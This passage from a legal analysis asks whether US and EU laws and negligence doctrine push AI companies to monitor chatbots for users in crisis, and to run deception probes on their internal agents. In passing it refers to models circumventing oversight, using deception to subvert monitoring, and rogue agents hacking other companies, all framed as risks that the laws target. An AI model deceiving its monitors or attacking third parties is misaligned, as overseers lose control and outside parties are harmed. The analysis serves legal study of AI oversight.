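A company that doesn't look for such threats won't "determine" that one exists, but other parts of the law reduce this problem. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess the foreseeable risks to children and take reasonable measures against them. Large companies must also have an independent auditor check their compliance, and must do so by the start of 2029 for existing chatbots. An auditor could ask why a company had built a probe and left it turned off.

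Adam's Law also affects what information is available for monitoring and replay. By default, a child's chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation to the next, but the law exempts information needed for the child's safety, so a monitor could still track warning signs over several nights. Once a company has notified a parent of a threat, or knows that its chatbot's conversations led a child to serious self-harm, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. It doesn't have to keep the version of the model that the child used, which engineers would also need for a replay.

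Children who suffer actual harm can sue over violations of the rules on crisis response, default settings and harmful replies, but not over a poor risk assessment. Bill summaries collected by CalMatters (2026) show that earlier drafts also included a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of harm to minors and a right to punitive damages, but lawmakers removed both. Business groups had objected to the bill as too prescriptive, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

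Another California bill was stricter about the detection method. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* describes a proposal to identify a user in crisis through "contextual analysis rather than keyword detection alone". A good text monitor would meet that standard without a probe, but the phrase screen in the student's case would not.

### Laws on the largest developers

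California's SB 53 concerns catastrophes rather than individual users in distress. The law, reprinted in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack by a largely unsupervised model, or a model that evades control.

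A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Researchers build deception probes to address that risk, but the law doesn't require a developer to use them or any other particular monitor.

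The developer must, however, follow whatever framework it publishes. If it writes that it runs probes on its internal agents and then switches the probes off, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that never mentioned probes would face no such penalty, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to describe safeguards in general terms. The duty to report incidents similarly gives developers a reason not to look for them. A developer has 15 days to report that a model has used deception to subvert its monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but the period starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

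Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalties. The law also does not cover capable models that developers train with less computation. However, starting by January 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk says Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature bring it closer to SB 53. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. Companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them are exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for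 Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The maker of a counselling app would therefore usually have no duties under the Act.

Both states' legislatures also declared that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. New York's declaration is in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A plaintiff could quote these declarations to show that lawmakers expected more than paperwork, but a declaration of purpose doesn't create an enforceable duty.

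### The European AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Kierans and colleagues explain that the Act presumes a model has the capabilities to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks.

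A code of practice published in July 2025 details the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Meta refused. The code's Safety and Security chapter deals mainly with weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over models and large-scale manipulation, so it offers the student little.

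The chapter requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, but safeguards need only be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough to withstand attempts to defeat them. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to reduce the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. Its examples of safeguards include monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, which a text monitor does. They also include emerging methods of making a model's written reasoning transparent or keeping a model from subverting other safeguards. A deception probe fits the last description, although the list doesn't mention activations.

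A developer can therefore comply without a probe if its other safeguards are good enough. But if its own tests showed that its text monitor missed many requests for help with weapons, and that a probe would catch them, the developer would struggle to argue that the text monitor alone was appropriate.

The European Commission enforces these rules and has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026. The Act gives injured people no right to compensation, and Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in early 2025. National law may fill part of this gap. In Germany, for example, a person can claim damages from someone who broke a law meant to protect people like them, but it isn't clear that German courts would treat Article 55 as such a law. Breach of a mandatory safety rule can also help a claimant under the EU's new product liability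 directive.

### When breaking a safety law proves negligence

American courts often let a plaintiff use a safety statute even if it doesn't create a right to sue. Under a rule called negligence per se, a person who breaks such a statute without an excuse is automatically negligent. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man was driving a buggy after dark without the lights the law required when a car hit and killed him. New York's highest court held that driving without the lights was negligence in itself, and that jurors could not overlook it.

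The statute must aim to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and to protect people like the plaintiff. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a storm washed sheep off a ship that lacked the pens required by law. The sheep's owner lost because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading, not to keep sheep on board. SB 243 passes this test for the student because it aims to protect chatbot users from suicide and self-harm, but SB 53 doesn't, because it is about catastrophes.

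A missing document is also a poor basis for the claim. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient became paralysed after treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor. New York's highest court held that she had to prove the treatment itself was careless, because the lack of a licence had not injured her. A court would probably reason similarly about a developer that failed to publish its safety framework.

States differ on how much a violation proves. Some treat it only as evidence of negligence. California presumes negligence, but a company can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done. If the student's company had asked experts to review its phrase screen and they had approved it, that might be enough.

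New York's companion law raises two further problems for a plaintiff. Its "reasonable efforts" requirement is close to the ordinary negligence standard, so proving a violation would take almost the same evidence as proving negligence without the statute. Courts also disagree about whether negligence per se applies when the legislature left enforcement to a public official. In any state, the plaintiff must still prove causation.

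### Does obeying the law protect a company?

A company that obeys every relevant statute can still be negligent, because courts usually treat statutes as minimum standards. In *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), a train killed a man at a street crossing in Detroit where he could not easily see it coming. Neither a statute nor the state's railroad commissioner had required a flagman there. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the jury could still decide that a careful railroad would have posted one.

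If a company runs a text monitor to comply with SB 243, the monitor is good evidence of care, but a jury could still find that the company should have added a probe. The company can't easily argue that SB 243 replaced the ordinary law of negligence, because the statute preserves duties under other laws. Adam's Law and SB 53 also preserve those duties.

Courts occasionally adopt a statute as the whole standard of care. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a child in California became severely disabled after taking aspirin whose label warned of the danger only in English, which his mother couldn't read. Federal and state rules required only English warnings. The California Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had no duty to add a Spanish one, partly because legislatures and agencies were better placed to decide when to require other languages. An AI company could argue that they are also better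 placed to choose among monitoring methods. But SB 243 doesn't choose a method, so it is hard to argue that the legislature considered probes and found them unnecessary.

Some states have statutes that give extra weight to compliance with government safety standards. Florida, for instance, presumes that a product is not defective if it met the standards relevant to the injury, those standards were meant to prevent that kind of harm, and the product had to meet them to be sold. To use this presumption in the Florida State University cases, OpenAI would need to identify such a standard for chatbots.

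### Laws that reject a duty to search

Some laws deliberately avoid making companies look for harmful material. American online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they know about it, but the federal statute doesn't require them to monitor users or search for it. The EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general obligation on online intermediaries to monitor what users send or store. (Britain is less hesitant. Its online safety regulator, Ofcom, recommends that certain services scan automatically for known abuse images.)

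An AI company could argue that if lawmakers won't compel a search even for child abuse, a judge shouldn't use negligence law to compel a search for signs of despair. The strength of that argument depends on why lawmakers made that choice, and their main reasons concern government searches, privacy and free speech.

The American statute partly reflects the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), a federal appeals court held that AOL was not acting for the government when it chose to scan emails for known abuse images, even though it had to report what it found. If Congress ordered the scanning, a defendant could argue that AOL was acting for the government and had searched his email without a warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Skinner v. Railway Labor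 Executives' Association* (1989), when it treated drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules as government searches, but it upheld the tests as reasonable.

This concern applies to a law that requires AI companies to send alarms to the police. It hardly applies if an alarm only changes the chatbot's reply, because then nobody is collecting evidence against the user.

The European rule has more to do with privacy and speech. In *Scarlet Extended v SABAM* (2011), a Belgian music-rights society wanted an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated songs. The EU's highest court refused to allow this because of the cost to the provider, the customers' privacy, and the danger that the filter would also block lawful material. The court later allowed a narrower kind of monitoring in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), where an Austrian politician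 wanted Facebook to remove copies of a specific insult.

The privacy objection is weaker for a probe than for a filter on private traffic. An internet provider can deliver a message without examining it, but a chatbot has to process every word to answer. Still, a probe creates new information, such as a score suggesting that a particular user is suicidal. Such a score may well count as health information, which European data protection law specially protects. A company would then need a legal basis for using the score and would be wise not to keep it longer than necessary.

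The speech objection also applies differently when a company monitors its own chatbot. A filter on a social network suppresses what one person says to another, while a probe usually controls the output of the company's own product. Users still have an interest in receiving lawful information, which is a reason to prefer mild responses over refusals, but not to do without a monitor.

These objections are weakest when a company monitors an agent working on the company's own systems. A probe for deception detects misconduct by the model, not by a customer, and stopping the agent doesn't restrict anyone's speech. The agent may handle other people's data, but the company can usually run the probe without showing that data to anyone. A legislature that wants to require internal monitoring would therefore face the fewest objections if it started with such agents.

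### What would the federal proposals change?

As of early December 2026, Congress has not enacted any of the main proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models. The publication Transformer compared three of them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so the right to sue under SB 243 would presumably survive.

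The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would change liability the most. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, such as an agent's break-in at another company. If that liability applied even to careful developers, the victim would not have to prove that a probe would have caught the agent. The developer would still have a financial reason to run a probe, because it would have to pay for any harm the agent caused. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might discover an unused detector before anyone was harmed. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

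Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Depending on its powers, the regulator might make internal monitoring a condition of approval, and a plaintiff could then try to argue that breaching that condition was negligence per se. But developers could cite the approval in their defence.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it would give a plaintiff little basis for claiming negligence per se. Its evaluations might still produce evidence about a model's dangers that an expert could use in court.

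Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that some senators from both parties want companies that make or use advanced models to face criminal as well as civil liability. The senators think this would encourage the companies to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Like the AI LEAD Act, any such bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by early January 2027.
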